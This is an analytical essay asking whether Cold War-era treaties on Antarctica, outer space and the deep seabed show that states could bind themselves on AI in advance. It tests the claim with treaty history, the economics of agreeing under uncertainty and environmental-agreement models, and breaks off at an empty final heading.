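# Uncertain Stakes and Early International Agreement on Antarctica, Outer Space, the Seabed and AI

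## What is the argument, and which treaties does it rest on?

Between 1959 and 1982, governments wrote rules for Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed before anyone was exploiting those places at scale. They gave up options they might later have wanted, including military bases in Antarctica, nuclear weapons in orbit and national ownership of the deep seabed. Such agreements are pre-emptive, meaning that states make a binding international commitment before the activity it limits is under way at scale.

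Pre-emptive agreements interest people who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), because some of the limits they want governments to accept concern systems that do not exist yet. If rival powers could accept limits on their own actions on the Moon during the Cold War, perhaps they could do the same with AI. One reply is that the earlier agreements were easy to reach because little near-term value was at stake and nobody knew who would benefit, so nobody had much reason to refuse. The reply has the following steps.

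1. When governments made the agreements, Antarctica, outer space and the deep seabed had little near-term value.
2. No state could tell who would benefit from them later.
3. These two facts caused the agreements.
4. AI has neither feature: its economic and military stakes are already large and visible, and a few leaders hold them.
5. So the three treaties are poor evidence that states will bind themselves on AI in advance.

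Someone who accepts the conclusion can still expect states to agree on AI, perhaps because they fear an accident or a war, but cannot cite these three treaties as grounds. The argument depends most on premise 3. Historians can check premises 1 and 2 against the record, but those premises describe only the circumstances in which governments signed, not why they signed. If governments signed because they feared a military contest, the treaties may still be a fair guide to AI, where governments have similar fears, and the contrast in premise 4 would matter much less.

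### What "uncertain stakes" can mean

People often shorten premises 1 and 2 to "uncertain stakes", a phrase that covers three conditions. A government can face any one of them without the other two.

Uncertain shares means not knowing which party will gain most, whatever the total turns out to be. For example, householders who pay into a mutual insurance fund can predict fairly well that fire will destroy one of their houses, but none of them knows whose, so they all have a reason to join.

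Uncertain size means not knowing how much there is to gain or lose in total. In spring, a farmer knows who owns the coming wheat crop but not what it will sell for, and may remove that uncertainty by selling it before the harvest at a fixed price. Forethought, a research organisation, uses both insurance and wheat as examples in its essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which treats uncertainty about each party's share and uncertainty about the total as grounds for different kinds of deal.

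Low present value means that gains are so distant or doubtful that a government loses little today by giving them up. Delay alone can make present value low. At 5 percent interest, a certificate that will pay its owner $1 million in a hundred years is worth about $7,600 now, even if everyone is sure of the amount and who will receive it.

Premise 1 is about low present value, and premise 2 is about uncertain shares. Neither is about uncertainty over the total value, though people often read that into premise 1 when they move from "nobody thought the minerals were worth much" to "nobody knew what the minerals were worth". These are different beliefs. An official who thinks the minerals are nearly worthless can sign them away expecting to lose little, but one who has no idea of their worth may prefer to keep the option because they might turn out to be worth a fortune.

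The treaties' implications for AI depend on whether states agreed because they were uncertain of their shares or because the domains had little present value. If uncertain shares led to agreement, large stakes are not in themselves an obstacle to a deal on AI, so long as the leading states doubt which of them will come out ahead. In Forethought's model, that doubt makes a deal between the United States and China attractive. If low present value led to agreement, the money and military advantage that AI already brings are the obstacle, even if states doubt who will eventually win. Premise 4 therefore makes two claims that need separate defence, since a state could know that AI is worth a great deal without knowing which country will gain most from it.

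### The three regimes

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Chile, France, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* identifies them as the countries whose scientists had been active in and around Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957–58. The treaty came into force on 23 June 1961. Its official text (United Nations, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1959) allows the parties to use the area south of 60 degrees south only for peaceful purposes, and bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste there. The parties do not give up existing territorial claims, but they may not make new claims or enlarge old ones while the treaty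 is in force. Each original party may send observers to inspect any station at any time. The treaty has no article on minerals.

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967 and came into force on 10 October. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* lists about sixty governments that signed on the first day, including the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. No state may claim sovereignty over outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body. The parties agree not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. The treaty does not prohibit conventional weapons in orbit. The Moon and other celestial bodies are for peaceful use only, and the treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests there,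 as the Antarctic Treaty does in Antarctica. Governments must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and they bear international responsibility for it.

Governments agreed on rules for the deep seabed in two steps, first a resolution and then a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) passed on 17 December 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, according to the Assembly's voting record. It described the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind, meaning that no state owns it and all are to share its benefits. It also ruled out appropriation, reserved the area for peaceful purposes and left the terms of mining to a later treaty. On 10 December 1982, the day it opened for signature, 117 states signed that treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, according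 to the United Nations (2014). The core articles of Part XI, which covers the deep seabed, are in the United Nations' *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*. They repeat the ban on sovereignty and vest all rights in the minerals in mankind as a whole, with an International Seabed Authority to act on its behalf. The Authority must provide for equitable sharing of the financial benefits, and the parties must cooperate with it in transferring mining technology to developing countries.

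The seabed fits the definition of a pre-emptive agreement less neatly than Antarctica or space does. The 1970 declaration was a non-binding resolution, and several major industrial powers did not vote for the treaty that followed. The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Harley, in a note for *Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly*, reported that the United States voted against and that the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, Italy and West Germany abstained. The convention came into force only on 16 November 1994 (United Nations, 2012). By then the General Assembly had adopted a further agreement that rewrote parts of Part XI. Treves, a judge of the tribunal that hears disputes under the convention, writes in the introductory note *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* that this agreement contained the amendments needed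 to make the convention acceptable to the industrialised states. The United States has still not joined the convention.

### The treaties as precedents for AI

Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind and a fellow at Cambridge, offered the Outer Space Treaty as an inspiration for AI governance in *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020), a post for the university's Bennett Institute for Public Policy. Governments had agreed on the treaty before anyone had walked on the Moon, and at a time that she judged "at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world". She saw several similarities to AI: the potential size of the scientific advance, uncertainty about when and how it would come, worry about what could go wrong, and tension between great powers. She acknowledged that the treaty's drafters did not foresee cheap launches or private companies with their own rockets, and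 that it does little about space debris. But she counted its narrow scope as a strength, because governments settled what they could instead of waiting until they could predict everything.

Harding had in mind uncertainty about the timing and method of a breakthrough, which is closer to uncertain size than to uncertain shares. She did not claim that Washington and Moscow were unsure which of them would gain, or that space was worth little to them, so her comparison does not address premises 1 and 2. Quartz's report on her post included an early version of premise 4 from Zia Khan, who led the Rockefeller Foundation's work on technology and innovation. Khan pointed out that algorithms, unlike the rockets of the 1960s, are already everywhere, and that businesses increasingly use them to automate their operations. He thought this difference made action more urgent, and he wanted a standing body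 that could adjust the rules as the world changed. He did not draw a conclusion like the one in line 5.

Forethought's essay uses the Antarctic Treaty differently. Article XII allows any party with a vote to call a review conference thirty years after the treaty entered into force. If an amendment approved by the conference does not take effect within two years, any party may give notice and leave. Forethought attributes the review provision partly to the signatories' ignorance of how valuable Antarctic resources would be to them, and adds that this arguably made the treaty feasible. Forethought also advises more generally that bargains which depend on shared uncertainty have to be made early, because they are no longer possible once the uncertainty ends. A reader who thinks the winners in AI are already visible could take this advice as grounds for pessimism, a position close to line 5.

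The Antarctic example supports premise 3 less well than it first appears to. Premise 3 is that ignorance made signing easier. But if governments wanted a review clause because they did not know what they were giving up, their ignorance was an obstacle to signing that the clause helped them overcome. The treaty gives no reason for the clause, and Forethought makes the point only in passing, so we would need to check the negotiating record to learn why governments wanted it.

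### What would count as evidence for premise 3

All three cases ended in some form of agreement, so they cannot show what would have happened if the stakes had been higher. The cases are also not independent, so they provide fewer than three separate tests. The State Department's history describes the Antarctic Treaty as the model for the Outer Space Treaty's concepts and some of its provisions, and President Eisenhower proposed in 1960 that governments extend the Antarctic principles to space. The 1970 declaration contains much the same formula of no appropriation and peaceful purposes. Some of the later agreement may therefore have resulted more from a convenient precedent than from new calculations about stakes.

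The most direct support for premise 3 would come from government papers in which officials advise signing because the area has no foreseeable use, or because they cannot tell whether their country would win or lose under the rule. The first reason would suggest that low present value mattered, and the second that uncertain shares did. For space, public statements hint at low present value. In September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister told the General Assembly that his government wanted an agreement to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and the American ambassador stated that the United States had no intention of putting weapons of mass destruction there. A country gives up little by promising not to do something it does not plan to do, but such a promise is not evidence of whether either side was unsure who would gain.

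Negotiating early could also help states agree. If premise 3 is right, agreement should become harder as organised interests form, such as firms, ministries or armed services that already profit from an activity and can lobby against limits on it. States should also tend to leave activities that are already profitable out of a treaty. The two seabed votes seem to fit this pattern, with no state opposed in 1970 and four opposed in 1982. But they are weak evidence, because the first vote was on principles and the second was on detailed terms for mining, payment and technology, and governments may simply have disliked the terms.

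Premise 3 would be doubtful if officials signed despite expecting large gains or knowing well enough who would collect them. Treves gives one reason to suspect that this happened with the seabed, where the talks began in 1967 with mineral nodules whose exploitation "seemed to promise substantial economic benefits". Space raises a similar doubt about premise 2, because in 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union were far ahead of everyone else. Neither could be sure of beating the other, but both could expect to do better than the other signatories.

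Rival explanations would also weaken the premise. According to the State Department, the Antarctic and space treaties were meant to prevent "a new form of colonial competition", which suggests that governments thought Antarctica and space might one day be worth competing for. Harding gives much of the credit to political leadership, particularly Kennedy's Moon programme. *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty*, an opinion article in The Space Review, attributes the agreement to loose wording that the powers chose deliberately to keep their options open. This explanation is only partly a rival, since a government that does not know what it will want from space has good reason to prefer loose wording.

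Comparison with other treaties is a stronger test. If states have reached agreements when the stakes were large and visible, low or unknown stakes are not necessary for agreement. If talks have failed over something of little value, such stakes are not sufficient either. Neither finding would refute a weaker version of premise 3, that low or unknown stakes only made agreement more likely. That version still gives some support to line 5, because an agreement reached under favourable conditions is a poor guide to the chances of agreement without them.

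## Why might not knowing who will gain make agreement easier?

Premise 3 needs a reason why a government would be more willing to sign a treaty when it cannot tell how it will fare under it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave one for uncertain shares in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They were writing about citizens and constitutions, though, not states and treaties.

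Buchanan and Tullock imagine self-interested people who must choose a voting rule before they have voted on anything. Each person knows that the group will make many decisions, but not which side he will be on each time. A rule that lets his allies overrule others this year may let others overrule him next year, so he prefers a rule that works well for the average member. Buchanan and Tullock compare him to a player discussing the rules of a game before it begins. No player can tell which rule will help him in a particular round, so they all want rules that make a good game.

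To work out how ignorant people have to be for uncertainty to make agreement easier, Buchanan and Tullock listed what would have to be true before someone pressed for a rule in his own favour. He would have to foresee which issues will come up and how some of them will turn out under the fair rule, dislike some of those results, and know of another rule that would improve them. Buchanan and Tullock accept that all this is often true. But he would also have to be confident that he would not lose more on the remaining issues under the other rule than he gained, which takes something close to omniscience, and he would have to persuade everybody else to adopt that rule.

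A treaty needs the consent of every state it binds, so a state that can see its own advantage will struggle to get a one-sided treaty, but it can still refuse a fair one. People who fail to agree on a constitution have no government, which is bad for nearly all of them. A state that rejects a treaty carries on as before, and a powerful state may be content with that. Buchanan and Tullock wrote that when a decision needs unanimity, each voter can hold out for the whole benefit of the agreement, and in a large group bargaining can then take too much time and effort to be worthwhile. Their theory also excludes societies in which one group is dominant and likely to remain so, because that group has no economic motive to share power equally. It applies where people move between groups and nobody can count on staying dominant. The equivalent condition for treaties is that the leading states doubt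 whether they will keep their lead.

Buchanan returned to the subject with Geoffrey Brennan in *The Reason of Rules* (1985), which distinguishes the rules people live under from the outcomes that emerge when they act within them. People choosing between rules can't be sure how they will fare, whereas they would know the winners and losers if they were choosing between outcomes. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a review of the book, accepts that this uncertainty greatly widens the scope for agreement but leaves open whether it is enough for unanimity.

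Oran Young, a political scientist then at Dartmouth College, applied these ideas to international regimes, the rules and institutions that states set up to manage a shared problem. His paper *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) asks why states succeed in creating regimes for some cross-border problems and fail with others that look similar. It proposes a model called institutional bargaining, in which states negotiate over rules that all of them must accept. Young referred readers to Buchanan and Tullock on the attractions of unanimity, and added that unanimity does not rule out threats, promises or side payments to win over reluctant parties. He also did not think that uncertainty was enough to produce a treaty. His *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) gives much of the credit for creating regimes to individual leaders who use their country's power, broker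 deals or supply ideas.

### The two veils

Young took the phrase "veil of uncertainty" from Brennan and Buchanan and distinguished it from the better-known veil of ignorance, which the philosopher John Rawls used to work out what justice requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the people choosing principles behind Rawls's veil know nothing of their personal characteristics or their social and historical circumstances. They cannot rig the rules in their own favor because they do not know, for example, whether they are rich.

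No diplomat is in that position, since a Norwegian negotiator, for example, knows that she represents Norway and roughly what Norway has and wants. In Young's version, she has trouble predicting how a particular set of rules will affect Norway's interests over time. Buchanan had taken a similar approach. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) describes him as relying on people's real uncertainty about their future circumstances instead of Rawls's formal veil.

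Young attributes the uncertainty to the "generality and longevity" of the rules, in a passage from his 1989 book *International Cooperation* that Arce and Sandler (2001) quote in *Transnational public goods*. It is easier to predict who will gain from next season's fishing quota than from a principle that will govern all fishing for fifty years. Negotiators can therefore increase the uncertainty by writing broader and longer-lasting rules. Zahrnt (2004), in *Effective Global Governance Structures*, adds that they can leave the wording imprecise or let a court settle the details later.

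However, Zahrnt reports a 1998 model by the political scientist James Fearon in which states bargain harder the longer they expect an agreement to last. A slightly better share is worth more over fifty years than over five, while another month of deadlock does the same harm in either case. A long treaty may therefore make it harder to predict who will gain, but also give each government more reason to fight over the terms.

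The economist John Harsanyi had used a veil of ignorance before Rawls but reached a different conclusion. According to Forethought's summary, Harsanyi's choosers weigh each position in society by its probability and pick the arrangement with the best average result, which leads them to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Rawls's choosers make the worst position as good as possible, a method called maximin. Suppose one arrangement gives half the population a welfare score of 10 and the other half 5, while a second gives everyone 6. Harsanyi's choosers take the first because its average is 7.5, while Rawls's take the second because nobody falls below 6.

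The theory of treaties is closer to Harsanyi's reasoning. In it, governments weigh their odds of doing well or badly, though unlike Harsanyi's choosers, they know who they are.

### How pooling makes both parties better off

Forethought works through an example with two parties, A and B, who face two equally likely outcomes. In one, A gets 100 units of some resource and B gets 25. In the other, the amounts are reversed. Both parties are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Forethought represents this by setting the utility of r units, or how much a party values them, at √r, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Without a deal, the expected utility of each party is

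½ × √100 + ½ × √25 = ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5.

If they agree in advance to split the total of 125 equally whatever happens, each is sure of 62.5 units, and √62.5 is about 7.91. Both are better off by about 0.41.

This gain can also be measured in units of the resource. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a party values as much as the gamble. Here it is 7.5², or 56.25 units. The deal guarantees 62.5 units, so each party would be willing to give up as much as 6.25 units to get it.

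Now suppose that A learns, before anyone has signed, that it will get the 100. Its utility is 10 if it keeps everything and 7.91 if it splits equally, so it refuses to share. B would still like to share, since its utility is only 5 otherwise, but it has nothing to offer in return. Because the total is fixed at 125, any gain for B is a loss for A, so A would reject any split that gave B more than 25.

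Most governments are somewhere between even odds and certainty. If A has a probability p of getting the 100 units, an equal split remains acceptable to it until p reaches about 0.58. Beyond that point, the parties can still agree on an unequal split. At p = 0.7, for example, A will accept anything above 72.25 units and B anything above 42.25. Those minimums add up to 114.5, which leaves 10.5 units to bargain over. In general, the amount left over is 50p(1 − p), which is 12.5 units at even odds, 4.5 when A has a 90 percent chance, and nothing when the winner is certain. So the parties can still gain from agreeing when they have some idea who will win, but the more they know, the less they gain and the more the terms favour the likely winner.

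Waiting for more information therefore reduces the amount left over, on average, even when one party is already ahead. Suppose that A's chance of winning is 70 percent today, and that news next year is equally likely to raise it to 90 percent or lower it to 50. The amount left over would then be 4.5 or 12.5 units, an average of 8.5, compared with 10.5 now. Forethought proves a similar result for its model of a deal between the United States and China.

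### Larger stakes make pooling more valuable

The example does not depend on the resource having little value. If we multiply every payoff by 100, each party gets either 10,000 or 2,500 units, with utilities of 100 and 50, so average utility without a deal is 75. Pooling guarantees each party 6,250 units, with a utility of about 79.06, so the gain in utility rises from about 0.41 to about 4.1. In units of the resource, the deal is now worth 625 to each party instead of 6.25.

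The exact increase in utility depends on using a square-root function. With a logarithmic function, which Forethought uses in its model of the great powers, the gain in utility is the same at any scale, but the value of the deal in units of the resource still rises a hundredfold. That rise matters because the resources needed for negotiation do not grow in proportion to the amount at stake. If talks use up 10 units per party, pooling is not worthwhile in the original example, where it brings only 6.25 units, but it is well worthwhile in the larger one.

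If governments signed the three treaties because they were unsure how much each would gain, the large stakes in AI would give them a stronger reason to negotiate, provided they did not know who would gain from AI.

This mechanism also requires risk aversion. If A and B valued every unit equally, a gamble averaging 62.5 units would be as good as a guaranteed 62.5, and they would gain nothing by pooling. A government that would rather take a chance on dominating its rival than settle for half would refuse the deal. The winner must also keep its promise to hand over 37.5 units, or 3,750 in the larger example, once the outcome is known. Higher stakes therefore increase the temptation to cheat as well as the value of the deal. Forethought points out that great powers have no higher authority to hold them to such a promise.

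For uncertainty to make agreement easier, it also has to be about each state's share of the gains. Zahrnt argues that when states know a deal will produce gains but not how they will be divided, they have an incentive to maximise the total. When they doubt whether the deal will work at all, they bargain as hard as before, and cautious states want it to cover less.

Negotiators can sometimes create useful uncertainty themselves. Arce and Sandler analyse a game in which two countries can each pay 2 units towards something that benefits both, such as eradicating a pest. If only one pays, it gains 1 after its payment and the other gains 3. If both pay, each gains 2 after any payment, and if neither pays, each gains nothing. Each country would like the other to pay. If each tosses its own coin to decide, neither pays in a quarter of cases, and the average gain is 1.5 per country.

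In Arce and Sandler's model, a treaty body chooses at random between three outcomes (the first country pays, the second pays, or both pay) and tells each country only its own instruction. The average gain rises to 2 because the body never chooses the outcome in which nobody pays. Neither country can do better by disobeying, since a country excused from paying gets 3, and one asked to pay does not know whether the other is paying too and on average would gain nothing by refusing. Arce and Sandler see a similar arrangement in peacekeeping, where governments can agree, before anyone knows where the next crisis will be, that countries near it will send most of the troops.

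This model gives only limited support to premise 3 because its countries are identical and know the size of the cost, but not who will bear it. Governments dividing the future wealth of an unexplored area may differ greatly from one another, and they do not know what that wealth will be.

### Low present value

A government might also agree early because what it gives up is worth little to it now. If it expects an area to yield 1,000 units 40 years from now, the present value at a discount rate of 5 percent is 1,000 / 1.05⁴⁰, or about 142 units. At 10 percent it is about 22. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone will be able to exploit the area, those figures fall to about 14 and 2.

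This explanation requires neither uncertain shares nor risk aversion, but it shows only why a government would not mind signing. The government still needs to gain something by signing, and fairly soon, because discounting also shrinks benefits that are 40 years away. For example, signing could save it the cost of a military base that it would otherwise build next year. With pooling, by contrast, the insurance is itself a reason to sign.

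The present value at a 5 percent discount rate is more than six times the value at 10 percent. Brennan and Buchanan argue that people rationally discount the future more heavily when they choose as a group than when they choose for themselves, and they see this as a reason to bind governments with rules. If they are right, governments may accept less than a private owner would in return for giving up distant prospects, although we cannot infer from this what rate any foreign ministry had in mind.

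Officials decide whether to sign based on what they believe at the time, and they can badly misjudge what a resource will be worth. Forethought notes that the first serious proposal to auction rights to the radio spectrum met with ridicule, yet the first such auction in the United States raised more than $600 million. An official who found the proposal ridiculous might have signed those rights away with little thought.

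The value a government gives up by keeping its promise also rises as the payoff approaches, even if nothing else changes. At a 5 percent discount rate, the same 1,000 units are worth about 614 when they are ten years away, more than four times what they were worth when the government signed.

### No organised interests

Governments also have to get treaties accepted at home. Young's articles cite the political scientist Robert Putnam, who described diplomacy as a two-level game in which negotiators must satisfy both each other and domestic groups that can block ratification.

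Suppose a treaty would cost a mining company $50 million a year and save 50 million taxpayers $2 each. The country would have a net gain of $50 million a year. But the company has reason to hire lawyers and lobbyists to stop the treaty, while few taxpayers would write a letter to save $2. If the government negotiates before the company exists, nobody has much reason to fight the treaty.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that people will insist on near-unanimity before they let a group restrict property rights it has already defined and accepted. In their zoning example, a city may need nearly all the neighbouring owners to agree before it changes the permitted use of a plot. A limit on mining could meet similar resistance once a government has issued licences, and much less before then, though Buchanan and Tullock were not writing about lobbying or treaties.

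Whether people organise to defend an activity does not depend on its total value. A small fishery may add almost nothing to national income and still have fierce defenders in the one port that depends on it, while a huge mineral deposit that nobody can reach has no workforce or shareholders. The absence of organised opponents is therefore a separate mechanism from low present value, though the two often occur together. Like low present value, it removes an obstacle to agreement without giving the government a reason to sign. Groups that want limits, such as scientists already working in an area, may provide that reason.

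### What each mechanism predicts

All three conditions are likely to hold before an activity begins and to weaken as it grows, so we can't tell which one mattered just because states agreed early. The terms for leaving a treaty may be more informative. Parties who want insurance need a commitment that lasts after they learn who has won, because the others are not insured if the winner can leave at that point. Forethought warns of a similar problem with agreements that expire on a fixed date. Whoever is stronger when the agreement expires can dictate the new one, and both sides may race to be in that position. By contrast, a government that signs because it thinks the area is nearly worthless should want an easy exit, in case it is wrong.

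Exit terms are an imperfect test. Zahrnt reports work by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos suggesting that states choose shorter agreements when they are less sure how the rules will work, so that they can revise the rules once they know more. A short term or a review clause could therefore reflect doubts about the treaty itself as well as low present value. Either would still fit poorly with the view that governments signed to insure themselves against losing.

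The mechanisms also differ in what happens when the activity becomes valuable. In a 1996 passage that Arce and Sandler quote, Young and Demko claimed that uncertainty about how a regime will affect its members encourages them to comply as well as to agree. This is plausible for rules that apply repeatedly, since a state that loses from them this year may gain next year. Buchanan and Tullock had decisions of that kind in mind. It is less plausible for a single division of resources, because the winner then has nothing left to insure against.

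When organised interests are involved, how long a treaty lasts may depend on how much it prohibits. A complete ban that governments enforce can stop a lobby from forming, because companies will not buy equipment they cannot use and officers will not build careers around a weapon they cannot have. A treaty that permits some exploitation allows an industry to develop, and that industry will want permission to exploit more.

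| Mechanism | Terms of the treaty | Ratification | Durability once value appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain shares | General rules for sharing gains, which can cover things of great value; long commitments that are hard to leave | Easy while nobody knows who will gain; states that discover they are ahead hold back | Lasts if fortunes keep changing or the parties can enforce it; otherwise the clear winner leaves or demands better terms |
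| Low present value | Broad promises to give up distant uses, with exploitation rules left for later; easy exit; current profitable uses left out | Little opposition, but little urgency unless the treaty brings some immediate benefit | Weakens as exploitation gets closer, even if every party expects an equal share |
| No organised interests | Strict limits on activities that nobody yet profits from; exemptions for established ones | Easy before firms, ministries or armed services have something to lose; harder if they organise during the talks | A complete ban may last by preventing a lobby from forming; partial limits weaken as an industry or armed service grows |

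## When does uncertainty make agreement harder?

In 1989 the economist Richard Cooper drew a different lesson from international cooperation in public health, suggesting that countries cooperate on a shared problem only once they have largely resolved their uncertainty about it. Kolstad and Ulph (2008), in *Learning and international environmental agreements*, contrast this with Young's view that negotiating positions harden once governments know who will win and lose. Economists have compared the two views by varying when countries learn the facts in models of environmental treaties.

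In the models, countries first decide whether to join a treaty and then how much pollution to cut. Members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while each outsider considers only itself. Since everyone benefits from cleaner air, a country may do better by staying out and letting others make the cuts. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Most of these models assume that governments care only about their average payoff, so the insurance in the earlier pooling example would be worth nothing to them, and if ignorance helps, it must be for another reason.

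### Uncertain shares

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, argue that coalitions form more easily among similar countries, and that countries are more alike before they learn how a problem will affect them. Their model has three countries with equal costs of cutting pollution but different benefits. Everyone knows the total benefit, but not how it will be divided. All three countries join the agreement if they negotiate before they find out, but only two or none join if they negotiate afterwards, and the expected total payoff is then lower.

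An example shows why, using the payoff function from *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010), which extended this model. Suppose each unit of pollution cut anywhere is worth 1 to country X, 2 to Y and 3 to Z, and cutting y units costs a country y²/2. Each unit is therefore worth 6 to the three countries combined, so under a joint treaty each country cuts 6 units, for a total of 18.

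Before the countries know which of them is X, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit. A country's expected payoff is 18 if it joins (2 × 18 − 18) and also 18 if it stays out, when it cuts 2 units and the others cut 4 each (2 × 10 − 2). The treaty holds only because Finus and Pintassilgo assume that an indifferent country joins.

Once the countries know their benefits, X gets nothing from the treaty, since its benefit of 18 equals its cost. If X left, it would get 10.5, because Y and Z would still cut 5 units each. No two-country treaty is stable either, so all three act alone, and their combined payoff is 29 instead of 54.

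Side payments can keep all three countries in this treaty. If each country compares staying with being the only one to leave, X needs at least 10.5 to stay, Y needs 18 and Z needs 22.5. That adds up to 51, less than the 54 the treaty produces. Z receives 36 under the treaty, so it can pay X 10.5 and still be better off than if it left. Unlike the known winner in the pooling example, Z has a reason to pay, since it wants X to cut pollution.

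The advantage of negotiating early also shrinks when there are more countries. Finus and Pintassilgo find that, with four or more countries, three join if they negotiate before learning their benefits and two if they negotiate afterwards. Kolstad and Ulph call Na and Shin's full agreement an artifact of having only three countries. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, also extended the model to more countries and found that negotiating before or after learning made no significant difference.

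Finus and Pintassilgo find that when ten or more countries can make side payments, their combined payoff is higher if they know their benefits before joining. Differences between members then increase what they can gain by cooperating, and the payments let them share that gain. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, reached a similarly favourable view of learning using a more detailed climate model with differing regions and side payments.

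Another argument is that uncertainty about who will gain can block a worthwhile deal. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (2009), a working paper by Finus and Pintassilgo that became a journal article in 2013, discusses work on trade reform by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. Suppose a reform would give 5 units each to 51 people and take 1 unit each from the other 49. If 49 of the winners already know who they are, the remaining 51 people know that only two of them will gain. Each of those 51 expects to lose about 0.76 units on average, so they vote down a reform that would benefit a majority.

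A treaty that needs every state's consent is even easier to block. Uncertainty helps in Na and Shin's model because all countries are equally ignorant, whereas in the trade example some people already know they will win. A government that suspects its rivals know more than it does may refuse terms it would accept if everyone were equally uncertain.

### Uncertain size

In another version of Finus and Pintassilgo's model, the countries are identical but do not know how much they will all benefit from cutting pollution. Three countries join the treaty whether they learn this early or late, so not knowing the size of the stakes brings in no extra members. The combined payoff is lower if they choose their cuts before learning the benefit, because they cannot match the cuts to it.

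Kolstad and Ulph agree that such ignorance does not increase expected membership, but find that it can raise total welfare. In their model, each country chooses whether to pollute. Polluting is worth 1 unit to the polluter and harms every country by the same uncertain amount. Suppose there are ten countries and the harm is equally likely to be 0.22 or 0.6 units. For stopping to be worthwhile for a group of countries, the group must have at least five members if the harm is 0.22, but only two if it is 0.6.

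In this model, a treaty has just enough members to make cutting pollution worthwhile for them. No member leaves, because the others would then resume polluting. If there were more members, one could leave and rely on the rest to keep cutting. Fewer members are needed when pollution does more harm, so more countries keep polluting when it is most damaging. The results for this example are as follows.

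| When countries learn the true harm | Members | Average combined payoff |
|---|---|---|
| After all decisions | 3 | −21.7 |
| Before joining | 5 if harm is low, 2 if high (average 3.5) | −23 |
| After joining, before deciding whether to pollute | 2 | −26 |

The average would be −31 if nobody cooperated and zero if everybody did. The last row has the worst result of the three because a treaty with two members achieves nothing when the harm turns out to be low. That row is also the closest to a treaty that governments sign early and apply after they have learned more. However, Kolstad and Ulph show that if low harm is likely enough, a larger and better treaty is also stable in the last row's case.

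In *Uncertainty, Learning and Heterogeneity in International Environmental Agreements* (2011), Kolstad and Ulph let the harm differ between countries. Expected payoffs were again highest in most cases when countries never learned the true harm, and in only a few cases when they learned it after joining. Kolstad and Ulph reach a different conclusion from Finus and Pintassilgo about the value of information, partly because members in their model face an all-or-nothing choice and cannot respond to higher harm by making larger cuts.

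Even when models allow for risk aversion, uncertainty can raise or lower participation in an agreement. *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty* (Boucher and Bramoullé, 2010) finds that uncertainty may increase participation when countries contribute directly to something that benefits all of them, but tends to reduce it when they try to limit something harmful. *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty* (Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel, 2014) finds that participation may rise if the environmental damage could suddenly become much worse.

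Overall, the models support premise 3 less than the phrase "veil of uncertainty" suggests. Finus and Pintassilgo conclude that uncertainty may help agreement when countries are less sure how the gains will be distributed than how large the total will be, especially if the countries turn out to be less alike than they expected. They regard cases where learning does harm as exceptions, and side payments can often remove the harm. The models describe pollution, where countries outside an agreement benefit from the restraint of those inside it. They fit a treaty on military bases less well, because a state that keeps the right to build bases may threaten those that have given it up.

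### An unknown threshold

Some treaties are meant to prevent a disaster that will happen only if countries together cross a certain limit. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) tested how uncertainty affects such cooperation in an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten.

Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. For every chip contributed, each member of the group received €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding. In other versions, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, or both were uncertain.

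Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, even when they did not know the size of the loss. When groups did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed.

The students' incentives explain why. If everyone contributes 15 chips, the group reaches 150 and each student pays €6. A student who then keeps a €1 chip saves €1 but loses €15.05, so nobody has a reason to cheat as long as the others keep their promises. The calculation is the same for a student who cares only about the average payoff if the loss is uncertain but averages €15.

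When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each student, and the €0.05 return brings the chip's value to €0.20. A student acting alone would not pay €1 for the chip, although it is worth €2 to the group. Even if the students contribute all their cheap chips, the group reaches only 100, where disaster is still certain.

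People can therefore cooperate without knowing how bad a disaster would be, but uncertainty about what would trigger it can prevent cooperation. Governments face this harder problem when they want to limit an activity that might become catastrophic at some unknown point. The experiment is less relevant to dividing minerals or territory, where there may be no such point.

### Hard bargaining over long agreements

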